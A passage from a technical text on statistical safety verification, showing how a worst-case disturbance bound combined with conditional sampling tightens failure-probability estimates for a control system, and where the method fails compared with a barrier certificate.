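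Every run in which all disturbances are at most 0.1 is therefore safe. Suppose the disturbances are normal with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the limit is five standard deviations. The chance that at least one of 100 disturbances exceeds it is 5.7×10⁻⁵. The tester draws a million runs from the remaining cases. For each run, they sample the first step at which a disturbance exceeds the limit, using the exact probability of each step. They keep all earlier disturbances below the limit and draw the later ones from P as usual. If no run fails, the upper bound is 1.7×10⁻¹⁰. The proof alone gives a bound of 5.7×10⁻⁵, and a million ordinary runs alone give 3×10⁻⁶.

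The same approach fails if the standard deviation is 0.05, as in the earlier barrier-certificate example. The limit is then only two standard deviations, so all 100 disturbances stay within it in less than 1% of runs. The remaining runs make up more than 99% of normal use, so sampling from them is hardly better than ordinary testing. The barrier certificate gave a bound of 1.2×10⁻¹² for this system because it averages over the disturbances, whereas the proof here must allow for all 100 disturbances acting in the same direction.
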